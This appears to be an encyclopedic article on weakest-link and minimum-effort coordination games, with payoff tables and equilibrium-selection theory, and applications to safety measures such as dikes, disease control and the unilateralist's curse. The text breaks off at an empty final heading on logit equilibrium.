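# Weakest-link and minimum-effort coordination games: why some safety measures work only if every actor adopts them

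## The weakest-link rule and the minimum-effort game

In a weakest-link problem, a group shares one outcome, and the member who does least determines it. A convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, and an aircraft cannot leave the gate until the slowest ground crew has finished. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) lists infectious disease control, computer network defence and airport security as other examples. In these cases, a virus or an attacker can enter at the least protected point and travel on from there. A careful party may gain little from its own care while somebody else stays careless, so some precautions are worth taking only if everybody takes them.

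The usual illustration of the weakest-link rule is Anarchia, an imaginary island with no government. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced it in a 1983 paper on public goods, which a whole community enjoys together. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. The land is flat, so if the sea comes over one dike it covers everything, even the plots of people who built high dikes. The lowest dike therefore sets everyone's protection. Under the weakest-link rule, the shared outcome equals the lowest individual contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, writes this as $X = \min x_i$, where $x_i$ is what citizen $i$ contributes and $X$ is what the community receives. Under the more familiar summation rule the outcome is the total of all contributions, and under the best-shot rule it is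 the highest one.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its terms, the citizens of Anarchia are the *players*. Each has a *payoff*, a number for how well that player does once everyone has chosen. Here it is the value of staying dry minus the cost of building. A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others have chosen. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing alone.

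The blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) describes an island with four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn, who can each build a high dike or a low one. Suppose Andy expects the other three to build high. A low dike would save him some work but flood his land, so he builds high. The others reason the same way, so four high dikes are a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose Andy expects Carl to build low. Andy's land will flood whatever he does, so he might as well save himself the work. Four low dikes are therefore an equilibrium too. Which equilibrium the owners reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

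Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook version of the game with two players. Contributing costs a player 1, and each player receives 2 if both contribute. Each therefore ends with 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a player who contributes alone ends with −1. Besides the two equilibria that Andy's reasoning would find, there is a third in which each player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to contribute. Against a coin-tosser, contributing brings 2 half the time and always costs 1, so it averages zero, the same as not contributing, and neither player has a reason to change. Experimenters mostly set such randomised equilibria aside and look at definite choices. The mathematics in the rest of this section also covers only definite choices.

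### The payoff formula and the table

Precautions usually come in degrees. The minimum-effort game, the standard formal version of a weakest-link problem, lets each player choose a level of effort. With $n$ players, player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = b \cdot \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - c \cdot e_i + K, \qquad b > c > 0.$$

Here $e_i$ is player $i$'s effort. Each player gains $b$ for every unit increase in the group's lowest effort and loses $c$ for every unit of their own effort. Every player also receives a constant $K$, which keeps payoffs from turning negative in experiments.

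If $c$ were zero, a player could never do worse by choosing the highest effort than by choosing any other level. If $c$ exceeded $b$, a unit of effort would lower a player's payoff even when everybody matched it, so nobody would supply more than the least possible. When $c$ is between zero and $b$, a unit of effort increases a player's payoff if it raises the group's minimum and is wasted otherwise. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reads the formula as a model of a team that splits its output equally. If all work equally hard, the output more than makes up for everyone's work, but a single shirker creates a bottleneck and the others' extra work is wasted.

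The best-known parameters come from an experiment in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Players choose one of seven effort levels, with $b = 20$, $c = 10$ and $K = 60$, all in US cents. Each cell gives one player's payoff.

| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
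| **1** | 70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **2** | 60 | 80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **3** | 50 | 70 | 90 | – | – | – | – |
| **4** | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – | – | – |
| **5** | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | – | – |
| **6** | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | – |
| **7** | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

The dashes mark impossible combinations, since the lowest effort in a group cannot be higher than one's own. If all players choose 7, each earns 20 × 7 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 130, the best result in the table. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns 20 × 1 − 10 × 7 + 60 = 10, the worst result. If all choose 1, each earns 20 × 1 − 10 × 1 + 60 = 70. The top row has a single entry because a player who chooses 1 earns 70 whatever the others do.

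### Why every common effort level is an equilibrium

If everyone in a group chooses 4, each player earns 100. A player who alone moves up to 5 pays another $c = 10$, but the lowest effort in the group is still 4, so that player's payoff falls to 90. A player who alone moves down to 3 saves $c$ but lowers the group's minimum, which takes away $b = 20$. Because $b$ is larger than $c$, this player's payoff also falls, again to 90. Larger moves in either direction lose proportionally more. Everyone choosing 4 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies at every other level, except that players can't go above 7 or below 1. The game therefore has seven of these equilibria, one for each cell on the table's diagonal.

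The general proof takes a few lines. Let $m$ be the lowest effort among the *other* players.

- If player $i$ chooses some $e_i$ at or above $m$, the group's minimum is $m$ and the payoff is $bm - ce_i + K$. It falls by $c$ with each unit of effort above $m$.
- If player $i$ chooses some $e_i$ at or below $m$, the group's minimum is $e_i$ itself and the payoff is $(b - c)e_i + K$. It rises by $b - c$ with each unit up to $m$.

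The payoff peaks at $e_i = m$. The best response is to match the lowest effort among the other players, which *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) writes as $BR_i(a_{-i}) = \min_{j \neq i} a_j$, where $a$ denotes the players' investments. When everyone chooses the same level, everyone is following this rule, so any common level is an equilibrium. When efforts are unequal, anyone above the group's minimum could get a higher payoff by lowering their effort to it, so no unequal set of efforts is an equilibrium. The equilibria are also *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, so the bad equilibria are as hard to leave as the good ones.

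With a continuous scale of effort, there are infinitely many equilibria. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) lets each player choose any effort from 0 to 1, with $b = 4$, $c = 2$ and no constant. Any common effort $e$ is an equilibrium and gives each player a payoff of $2e$, so each player gets 1 if everyone chooses one half and 2 if everyone chooses 1. Full effort by everyone is the only efficient equilibrium, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another.

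Having so many equilibria limits what the equilibrium concept can predict. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (2016) points out that the set of equilibria does not depend on the number of players, or on the cost of effort as long as it stays below the benefit. With the payoffs in the table, there are seven equilibria whether the game has two players or two hundred. The set of equilibria therefore can't be used to predict how adoption of a precaution depends on its cost or on whether three parties or thirty must adopt it, though one would expect both to matter a good deal.

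### Shared preferences and doubt about others

When everyone chooses the same effort $e$, each player earns $(b - c)e + K$. In the table, this payoff rises in steps of 10 from 70 at level 1 to 130 at level 7. Every player ranks the seven equilibria in the same order, and the top one is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is better for every player than any other. Players have no reason to free-ride there, because a player who does less than the rest lowers their own payoff along with everyone else's. Crawford concludes that coordination games of this kind involve no incentive problem in the usual economic sense. The efficient outcome is itself an equilibrium, so a group that reached it would need neither fines nor subsidies to stay there.

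*Strategic uncertainty*, doubt about what the other players will choose even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs, can keep a group from reaching the efficient equilibrium. As the top and bottom rows of the table show, a player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 if all the others choose 7, and loses 60 if even one of them chooses 1. In *When and Why?*, a survey of the experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) describe this as a tension between the secure action and the risky action that the efficient equilibrium needs. The doubt can arise even if nobody is foolish or ill-disposed. A player may understand the game perfectly, believe that everybody else does too, and still be unsure whether the others are confident of one another. In Crawford's account, choosing the highest effort is rational only for a player who thinks it is so obviously right that everybody will trust everybody else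 to see that.

A *coordination failure* occurs when a group settles on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one. The term is slightly odd, since four islanders who all build low dikes have matched one another exactly. Devetag and Ortmann note that some writers instead use it for a group whose choices are so scattered that they form no equilibrium at all. Safety problems usually involve the first kind of failure, a stable state of mutual neglect that no single party can end by taking more care.

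Hirshleifer's 1983 paper predicted that everyone on Anarchia would build a high dike. The diagram in the 1985 correction shows how this prediction arises. It plots the best responses of two islanders, and the two curves overlap along a stretch of the line where both dikes have the same height. Every point on that stretch is an equilibrium, and Hirshleifer put the outcome at its upper end. The later textbook that Brooks quotes defends this choice as "sensible" because, if the players' choices are going to match anyway, they will plausibly match on contributing. This argument has some force, but it assumes that players are sure of matching, which they have reason to doubt, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not favour the top of the range. *Flooding and the weak link game* calls Hirshleifer too optimistic, citing experiments in which people usually ended up somewhere worse. Devetag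 and Ortmann read the experimental record more hopefully and judge coordination failure to be the exception. The theory does not determine which equilibrium players will reach, so this remains a dispute about the facts.

The players also need to have the same stakes to agree on which equilibrium is best. In Hirshleifer's diagram, one islander would stop building at a lower height than the other. Beyond that height, raising both dikes helps the more worried islander at the expense of the less worried one, so some of the ordinary conflict of interest returns.

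### Where the island is a poor model

Brooks's more basic objection to Anarchia is that nothing in the story prevents a citizen from building a dike around their whole plot, including the inland border. Brooks imagines a square island that two owners divide in half. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the border between them adds a third. An owner who distrusts the neighbour can build three sides of dike instead of two and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The two can then have different amounts of protection, so the weakest-link rule no longer holds. The remaining collective problem is mostly waste. If the neighbour then dikes the other half of the coast, the pair will have built five sides of dike, when four around the shore would have kept them both dry.

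The objection is sound, and it gives a test for calling a safety measure a weakest-link problem. The description fits only if careful parties cannot isolate themselves from careless ones without unacceptable losses. In a related observation about their own examples, Riedl and colleagues note that members of a work team can hardly avoid each other, at least in the short run, whereas a government can restrict travel from countries with weak precautions and a network administrator can refuse connections from unsafe machines.

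*Flooding and the weak link game* describes a variation on the island of Anarchia in which a precaution needs everyone's participation but the harm does not fall on everyone equally. Four neighbours own land along a stream, and each can clear the debris from their own stretch. If all four do, the water reaches the sea and nobody floods. If Andy, at the top, and Babs, just below him, both leave their debris, the water backs up and floods only Andy's land. Andy gains nothing by clearing his stretch while Babs's is blocked, and the other three are already dry, so nobody has a reason to act. As on Anarchia, there is a good equilibrium and a bad one, but here a single owner bears all the damage in the bad one. The people whose help is essential to a precaution may therefore be the ones with the least to lose.

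### From public goods to macroeconomics and the laboratory

The structure is much older than Anarchia. Crawford traces it to the stag hunt that Rousseau described in 1755, in which each hunter's success depends on the others keeping to the hunt. Modern work on it began with two papers in the same year, Hirshleifer's and Bryant's (1983) *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*. Bryant's paper brought the minimum into macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) explains how Bryant's model works. Output per head equals the lowest input that anyone supplies. People value consumption and dislike effort, so nobody would want to exceed some effort level $\hat{e}$ even if everyone else did. Up to $\hat{e}$, each person's best response is to match the others. Every common effort from zero to $\hat{e}$ is therefore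 an equilibrium, and the higher ones are better for everyone. An economy can stay at low output even though its people are able and willing to produce more, because none of them gains by working harder alone.

Cooper and John found two properties that this model shares with other accounts of unemployment. The first is *spillovers*, meaning that what one party does changes the payoffs of others. The second is *strategic complementarity*, meaning that when others do more, one's own best response is to do more as well. In their framework, complementarity is necessary for several symmetric equilibria to exist, and positive spillovers make the higher equilibria better for everyone. Bryant's model has both properties, though the minimum function has a kink and their general results assume smoothness. The model appealed to economists partly because it explained a slump without irrational expectations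 or the rigid wages and prices that earlier Keynesian explanations had relied on.

The theory does not determine which equilibrium real people will reach, so economists ran laboratory experiments to find out. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the weakest-link rule with the summation and best-shot rules. When subjects moved one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule. When they chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the ideal. Players who move later have less to guess because they can see what earlier players have done. Subjects in the 1990 experiment behind the payoff table had no such help. They chose simultaneously and could not talk to one another, so each had to guess what the others would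 do.

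## How it differs from public goods games and stag hunts

A group can neglect something that would benefit all its members even when none of them doubts the others. In the linear public goods game, the standard experimental model of free-riding, each member does better by giving nothing, even if certain that everyone else will give. Reassurance about the others would not help such a group, though it may be almost all that a group in a weakest-link problem needs. The remedy for a safety problem therefore depends on which game it resembles.

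### One set of payoffs under three rules

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, used a single payoff formula to compare the rules. Four team members each start with an endowment $e$, and member $i$ puts an amount $x_i$ into a joint project. That member earns

$$\pi_i = (e - x_i) + 2F,$$

where $F$ is the average, the lowest or the highest contribution in the team. The average is just the total divided by four, so it stands for the summation rule. When $F$ is the lowest contribution, the formula is a minimum-effort game with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $K = e$. The table takes an endowment of 10 and gives one member's earnings from contributing all of it or none.

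| The other three give | Own contribution | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 10, 10 and 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 10, 10 and 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the summation rule, a player gets back half of each unit they give, whatever the others do. Giving nothing is always the best response, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. Everyone then earns 10, although everyone could have earned 20. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player, two-choice game with this structure.

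Under the weakest-link rule, giving nothing is the best response only if somebody else gives nothing, whereas under the best-shot rule a member gains by giving only if nobody else gives. In each pure-strategy equilibrium of the best-shot game, one member contributes the whole endowment and earns 20 while the other three earn 30, so each would prefer that someone else give.

Engineers meet the same patterns in systems with several components. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, treats reliability as a public good that different people pay for. A series system, which works only if every component works, often produces a coordination game, while a summation system often produces a prisoner's dilemma. A parallel system, which needs only one working component, often produces a conflict among its owners over who should pay.

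Low contributions alone are not enough to identify the rule, since Croson and colleagues found that teams gave only 22 to 35 per cent of their endowments on average under all three. But the rule affects which remedies can work. Suppose the team denies its lowest contributor any share of the project unless all members have given the same amount. Under the summation rule, a member who drops from 10 to 9 while the others stay at 10 would ordinarily gain half a unit. With exclusion, that member's earnings fall from 20 to 1. Any level of giving is now an equilibrium if all members choose it, so the threat of exclusion turns a public goods game into a coordination game. Under the weakest-link rule, every such common level was already an equilibrium, and exclusion does not change the set of equilibria.

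Group size also affects public goods games and weakest-link games differently. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers a city whose defence may depend on its wall-builders' combined effort or on the lowest point of the wall. If effort adds up and the builders are identical, a larger population makes more effort worthwhile, because each unit protects more people. But the equilibrium total stays at what a single builder would have supplied, so the gap between private and common interest widens as the group grows. If the lowest point decides, the best equilibrium gives the efficient amount of protection at any group size. A larger group therefore gives identical players no new reason to shirk, although each player then depends on more people.

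Varian also shows that the right liability rule depends on how individual efforts combine. When efforts add up, a court can induce the right amount by making the party who could have prevented a failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. When the lowest effort determines the outcome, this kind of strict liability is generally inadequate. A negligence rule, under which a party owes damages only if its care fell below a set standard, works better. Universal compliance is then one of many equilibria, and the standard helps partly by giving everyone the same level to expect. Such a standard is a *safety floor*, a minimum level of precaution that every relevant actor is meant to meet.

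Hirshleifer used the prediction that free-riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. A community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty, which comes close to the weakest-link case. These incentives can explain the behaviour only if people also expect their neighbours to do their part.

### The smallest minimum-effort game is a stag hunt

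If the team has only two members, who each give either 10 or 0, the weakest-link game is Rousseau's stag hunt. A member who gives 10 earns 20 if the other does the same and 0 otherwise, while a member who gives nothing earns 10 either way. Similarly, either hunter can catch a hare alone, but one who waits for the stag without help goes hungry.

Devetag and Ortmann accordingly class stag hunts as a special kind of minimum game. In the version they treat as the standard experimental example, a player who makes the risky choice earns 1,000 if the partner does too and 0 if not, while the safe choice always earns 800. With efforts of 0 and 1, the minimum-effort formula produces these payoffs when $b = 1{,}000$ and $c = K = 800$. A player who makes the risky choice stands to gain 200 or lose 800, compared with a gain or loss of 10 in the team example. This difference affects which equilibrium is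 risk-dominant, or safer when players doubt each other. Some stag hunts don't fit the minimum-effort formula because they pay the hare hunter more when the other hunter goes after the stag, perhaps because there are more hares to catch. In a minimum-effort game, the player with the lowest effort earns the same however much more the others do.

Additional players make the good outcome more fragile, because one defector is enough to spoil it. In the team example, giving 10 is worthwhile only if the chance that *all* the others give 10 is above one half. Suppose each of them independently does so with probability 0.9. With one partner, the chance is 90 per cent, so giving 10 is worthwhile. With seven partners, it is $0.9^7$, or about 48 per cent, so giving 10 is no longer worthwhile, even though each partner's probability of giving 10 is still 0.9.

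Dividing the players into teams does not help if payoffs depend on the lowest effort across all teams. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a game of this kind to study language models. Ten players form two groups, and each earns twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus their own effort. A single low choice in one group can therefore eliminate the other group's reward, even if that other group coordinates perfectly.

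With more than two effort levels, coordination can partly fail. Two hunters with two choices either catch the stag together or end up with hares. In the seven-level game of the previous section, a group can also settle anywhere between the best and the worst level. This is often true of safety practices, where every company in an industry may meet a common standard that none would exceed alone, even though all of them would prefer a stricter one.

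### Thresholds, weaker links and products

Many precautions need help from most people but not everyone. In a threshold game, the benefit arrives once the total contribution reaches a set amount. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a two-player example in which each participant can recycle up to 56 items and the pair must recycle 84. Neither can reach 84 alone, so if one does nothing, the other should do nothing too, which makes complete neglect an equilibrium. The other equilibria are the splits that add up to exactly 84, such as 42 each or 56 and 28. As in the minimum-effort game, both success and complete neglect are stable. Here, however, one participant can make up part of the other's shortfall, so the two may disagree about how to share the work. If the threshold were 112, both would have to recycle all 56 items, and a shortfall by either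 would make the pair miss the threshold.

In a *weaker-link* problem, the smallest contribution counts most but not exclusively. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define it as a problem where adding one unit to the smaller contribution raises the benefit more than adding it to the larger one. They consider this form more common among international problems than the strict weakest-link rule, and their examples include pest eradication and protection against computer viruses. Even a dike can be a weaker-link problem, since on an uneven island a higher stretch may give some protection even if another is low.

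In two example games, two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Each cell below gives one player's net payoff, first for the case where the benefits of additional units shrink slowly, then for the case where they shrink quickly.

| Own units | Other player gives 0 | Other player gives 1 | Other player gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3.5 |
| **1** | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4.5 |
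| **2** | −1 / −0.5 | 2 / 2.5 | 4 / 4 |

With the first numbers, seven of the nine combinations are equilibria. In three of them the players contribute equally, and these are also equilibria under the strict weakest-link rule. In the other four, one player gives one unit more than the other. A small change in costs could remove several of the seven, because a player whose partner gives 1 earns 2 from any choice.

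With the second numbers, no equal contribution is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, one player gives 1 unit and earns 1, while the other gives nothing and earns 3, although both would earn 4 if each gave 2. If the players can give only 0 or 1, this is the game of Chicken, in which each player would rather the other took the costly step but will take it if the other does not. The smallest contribution still counts most, but the problem is now free-riding. "Everyone is only as safe as the least careful" can therefore be roughly true of a problem that is not a minimum-effort game.

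Reliability often works as a product of probabilities. If a system needs all its components and they fail independently, the chance that it works is

$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n,$$

where $r_i$ is the reliability of component $i$. Four components with a reliability of 0.9 give a system reliability of about 66 per cent. If one component drops to 0.5, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Perfecting the other three would bring it back up to 50 per cent but no further. Improvements to the least reliable component are worth most, as in a weaker-link problem, and numbers matter even when everyone is careful: a hundred components at 0.99 give a system that works only 37 per cent of the time.

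Whether such a system behaves like a minimum-effort game depends on the price of precautions. Suppose four parties each run one component, a working system is worth 100 to each of them, and a precaution raises a component's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9. If the other three parties have all taken the precaution, taking it is worth 29 to the fourth. That value falls to 16 if one of the three has not taken it, and to 9 if two have not. At a price of 10, a party should take the precaution despite one careless partner but not despite two. At a price of 20, one party's lapse makes the precaution a waste of money for the rest, as on Anarchia.

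### Restraint and the unilateralist's curse

A single actor can cause some harms. If any of several laboratories could publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, the public is safe only as long as all of them hold back. This situation follows the best-shot rule if publication counts as the contribution, since one publication is enough, but the weakest-link rule if restraint does, since the least restrained laboratory determines everyone's safety.

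The rule describes how the laboratories' choices combine, but not why one of them might publish. A laboratory might publish because it doubts that the others will refrain, and sees no point in giving up the credit for a discovery that someone else will publish anyway. This is the minimum-effort game, and credible assurances could help. A laboratory might also publish because it would gain more from publishing than it would lose from the harm. In the formula, the cost of restraint, $c$, then exceeds its benefit, $b$, and the laboratory will publish even if it is sure that everyone else will refrain, unless its incentives change.

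It might also sincerely believe that publication would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a group whose members all care about the common good but estimate the value of an action differently. Each acts if their own estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, let $p$ be the probability that any one member wrongly judges it positive. If the $N$ members err independently, the probability that at least one acts is

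$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

In one example of the *unilateralist's curse*, an action has a true value of −1, and each person acts if they estimate its value to be positive. Their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, so a group can go wrong even if its members are unbiased and unselfish.

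Players in a minimum-effort game agree on the best outcome but are unsure what the others will do, whereas a unilateralist may know what the others will do and disagree with them about what is best. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. A promise of restraint from the nineteen would change nothing, because the twentieth never doubted that they would hold back. It could help if each actor allowed for the possibility that it is the outlier, or deferred to a group decision. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974 until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines.

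The unilateralist's curse can also block an action that needs everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) retells a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if every being weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A country that declines to ratify a treaty may distrust the other signatories or simply think the treaty is a bad one. Its refusal looks the same either way. In a note to an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas distinguish these cases from ones involving self-interest, where an actor may go wrong because private and common interests diverge.

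Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour deference, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good against the wishes of their peers. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some excess of lone action was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the concession as evidence against the whole proposal. This dispute has little bearing on weakest-link problems, where no actor is defying the others' judgement and all would welcome the same outcome.

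### Three questions to ask of a safety measure

Three questions distinguish most of these cases. Can others compensate for one party's lapse? Is a party better off taking care when all the others do? Is it still better off taking care when one of the others does not? "Better off" here refers only to the party's own benefits and burdens, not to what its care does for anyone else.

| Game | Can others compensate? | Does care pay when all others take care? | Does it still pay when one does not? |
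|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effort game | No | Yes | No |
| Linear public goods game | Yes | No | No |
| Best-shot game with three or more players | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold with room for lapses | Up to a point | No | Only if the others would now fall short |
| Weaker-link or product form | In part | Often | Depends on the price of care |
| Restraint with a large private gain from acting | No | No | No |

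Only the answers no, yes and no, in that order, describe a minimum-effort game. If the second answer is no, the parties need some reward or penalty, because each would do better by neglecting the precaution even if it fully trusted the others. If the third answer is yes, careful parties will keep taking the precaution on their own, and the remaining task is to help or persuade the party that doesn't. The questions assume that the parties agree on what the precaution is worth. If they disagree, the unilateralist's curse may apply whatever the answers are. The questions also don't cover the weakest-target game, in which an attacker seeks out the least protected party and harms only that one.

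The answers depend on the measure and can differ within one field. In *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, Sandler (2023) lists disease surveillance under the weakest-link rule, because an outbreak can go unnoticed wherever monitoring is poorest. The presentation lists containing an outbreak as a weighted sum, in which some countries' efforts count for more than others'. Vaccine development is close to best-shot. Arce and Sandler point out that the world needed only one good polio vaccine, though the second also proved useful.

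## Theory: which equilibrium players reach

When a precaution has the minimum-effort structure, players can settle at universal care, universal neglect or any common level in between, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not rank these outcomes. Game theorists have proposed *refinements*, extra conditions that rule out fragile equilibria. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, keeps an equilibrium only if players would stick to it despite a tiny chance that the others slip. All seven equilibria of the standard game pass this test because they are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, and a small enough chance of someone else's slip cannot outweigh that loss. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that such refinements take players' beliefs as given, although the difficulty is to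 explain how players come to hold them.

Randomised equilibria do respond to the cost of effort, but in the wrong direction. Suppose two players can choose only 1 or 7. Each is indifferent between them only if the other chooses 7 with probability $c/b$. This probability rises when effort becomes more expensive, so in equilibrium players choose high effort more often. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, call this property perverse. They report that some theorists consider experiments on coordination games useless because the theory allows almost any result. Goeree and Holt draw the opposite conclusion, that theorists can use regularities in people's behaviour to work out which selection rule to look for.

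### Payoff dominance and maximin

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of equilibrium selection that gives priority to payoff dominance. The theory predicts that if one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, players choose it. In the standard game this means every player chooses 7, regardless of the number of players. The prediction doesn't account for strategic uncertainty.

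A *maximin* player compares the worst possible result of each choice and picks the choice whose worst result is best. In the standard game, the worst case is always that someone else chooses 1. An effort of $e$ then pays $80 - 10e$ cents, which is 70 for a player who chose 1 and 10 for a player who chose 7. The maximin choice is therefore 1, however little effort costs. If a unit of effort cost a tenth of a cent, a maximin player would still choose 1, even though choosing 7 would risk only 0.6 cents for a chance to gain 119.4.

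These two rules give opposite predictions, but neither prediction changes with the cost of effort or the size of the group. A prediction that does change with them has to depend on how likely the other players are to choose high effort.

### How much confidence high effort needs

Suppose again that players can choose only 7 or 1, and let $p$ be the chance that all the others choose 7. With the standard payoffs, high effort brings 130 or 10 cents and low effort a sure 70, so high effort pays if

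$$130p + 10(1 - p) > 70,$$

that is, if $p$ exceeds one half, as in the team example of the previous section. For other payoffs the threshold is $c/b$.

That example also showed that a larger group needs more reliable members. If each of the other $n - 1$ players independently chooses 7 with probability $q$, then $p = q^{n-1}$, and high effort pays if

$$q > \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

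The table gives this minimum reliability. The middle row is for the standard payoffs.

| Cost as a share of benefit, $c/b$ | Pair | Group of 8 | Group of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 82% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 3/4 | 75% | 96% | 98% |

Halving the cost of effort greatly reduces how dependable partners must be in a pair, but only slightly in a group of 15. When many parties must take a precaution, they therefore need to be able to depend on one another heavily, even if the precaution is low-cost.

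The calculation assumes that the others decide independently. If they all rely on the same signal, such as a published standard that either everyone trusts or nobody does, their choices are correlated. If the correlation is perfect, a player needs only 50 per cent confidence in the signal, however large the group.

With all seven effort levels available, a moderately doubtful player may do best by choosing a middle one. Raising effort by one level costs $c$ and brings $b$ if everyone else chooses at least the new level, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that exceeds $c/b$. Suppose a player thinks the lowest effort among the others will be 7 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.3. With the standard payoffs, choosing 7 earns 76 cents on average, choosing 4 earns 82 and choosing 1 earns 70. If the player chooses 4, more confident players then have a reason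 to lower their own effort.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten also defined risk dominance, which their theory uses when payoff dominance does not decide between equilibria. For two players with two adjacent effort levels, Goeree and Holt explain it by comparing the losses from deviating. If both players choose low effort, a player who alone switches to high effort loses $c$, and if both choose high effort, a player who alone switches to low effort loses $b - c$. Low effort is risk-dominant if $c > b - c$, or equivalently if $c/b > 1/2$. High effort is then worthwhile only if a player is more than 50 per cent confident that the partner will also choose it.

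In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, the losses are 800 and 200, so the safe choice is risk-dominant. With $b = 20$ and $c = 10$, the two losses are equal, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Theorists do not agree on how to extend risk dominance to larger groups or continuous effort. One approach compares the equilibria two at a time. Riedl and colleagues note that, by this test, the lowest-effort equilibrium beats every other equilibrium in the standard game with larger groups.

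### The potential function

Another way to extend the comparison uses a *potential function*, a single function of everyone's choices. Whenever one player alone changes effort, its value changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is

$$V = b \cdot \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - c \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

To check this, suppose only player $i$ changes effort. The other players' costs stay the same, so $V$ changes by $b$ times the change in the minimum, minus $c$ times the change in $e_i$. Player $i$'s payoff changes by the same amount. At a maximum of $V$, no player can gain by changing alone, so the maximum is a Nash equilibrium.

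In equilibrium everyone chooses a common effort $e$. The efforts then add up to $ne$, and

$$V = (b - nc)e.$$

The potential $V$ is largest at the highest common effort if $nc$ is less than $b$, and at the lowest if $nc$ is greater than $b$. Cost and group size affect which equilibrium has the highest potential, but neither changes the set of equilibria. For two players, the condition is the same as for risk dominance. With the standard payoffs, $V$ is zero at every common effort level for a pair and largest at level 1 for any bigger group. If effort cost 1 cent per unit instead of 10, level 7 would have the highest potential in groups of up to 19.

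The players' combined payoff, $n(b - c)e + nK$, always rises with the common effort. Potential does not measure this welfare, because $V$ includes everyone's costs but the benefit of the minimum only once. Potential is useful for comparing how hard it is to move between equilibria. Suppose 15 players at level 7 drop to level 1 one after another. The first player loses 60 cents, but each of the other 14 gains 60 by following, because the group's minimum has already fallen. On the way back up, the first 14 players each lose 60 and only the last one gains. The net gain on the way down is 780 cents, which is how much larger $V$ is at level 1 than at level 7.

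### Noisy choices and the logit equilibrium

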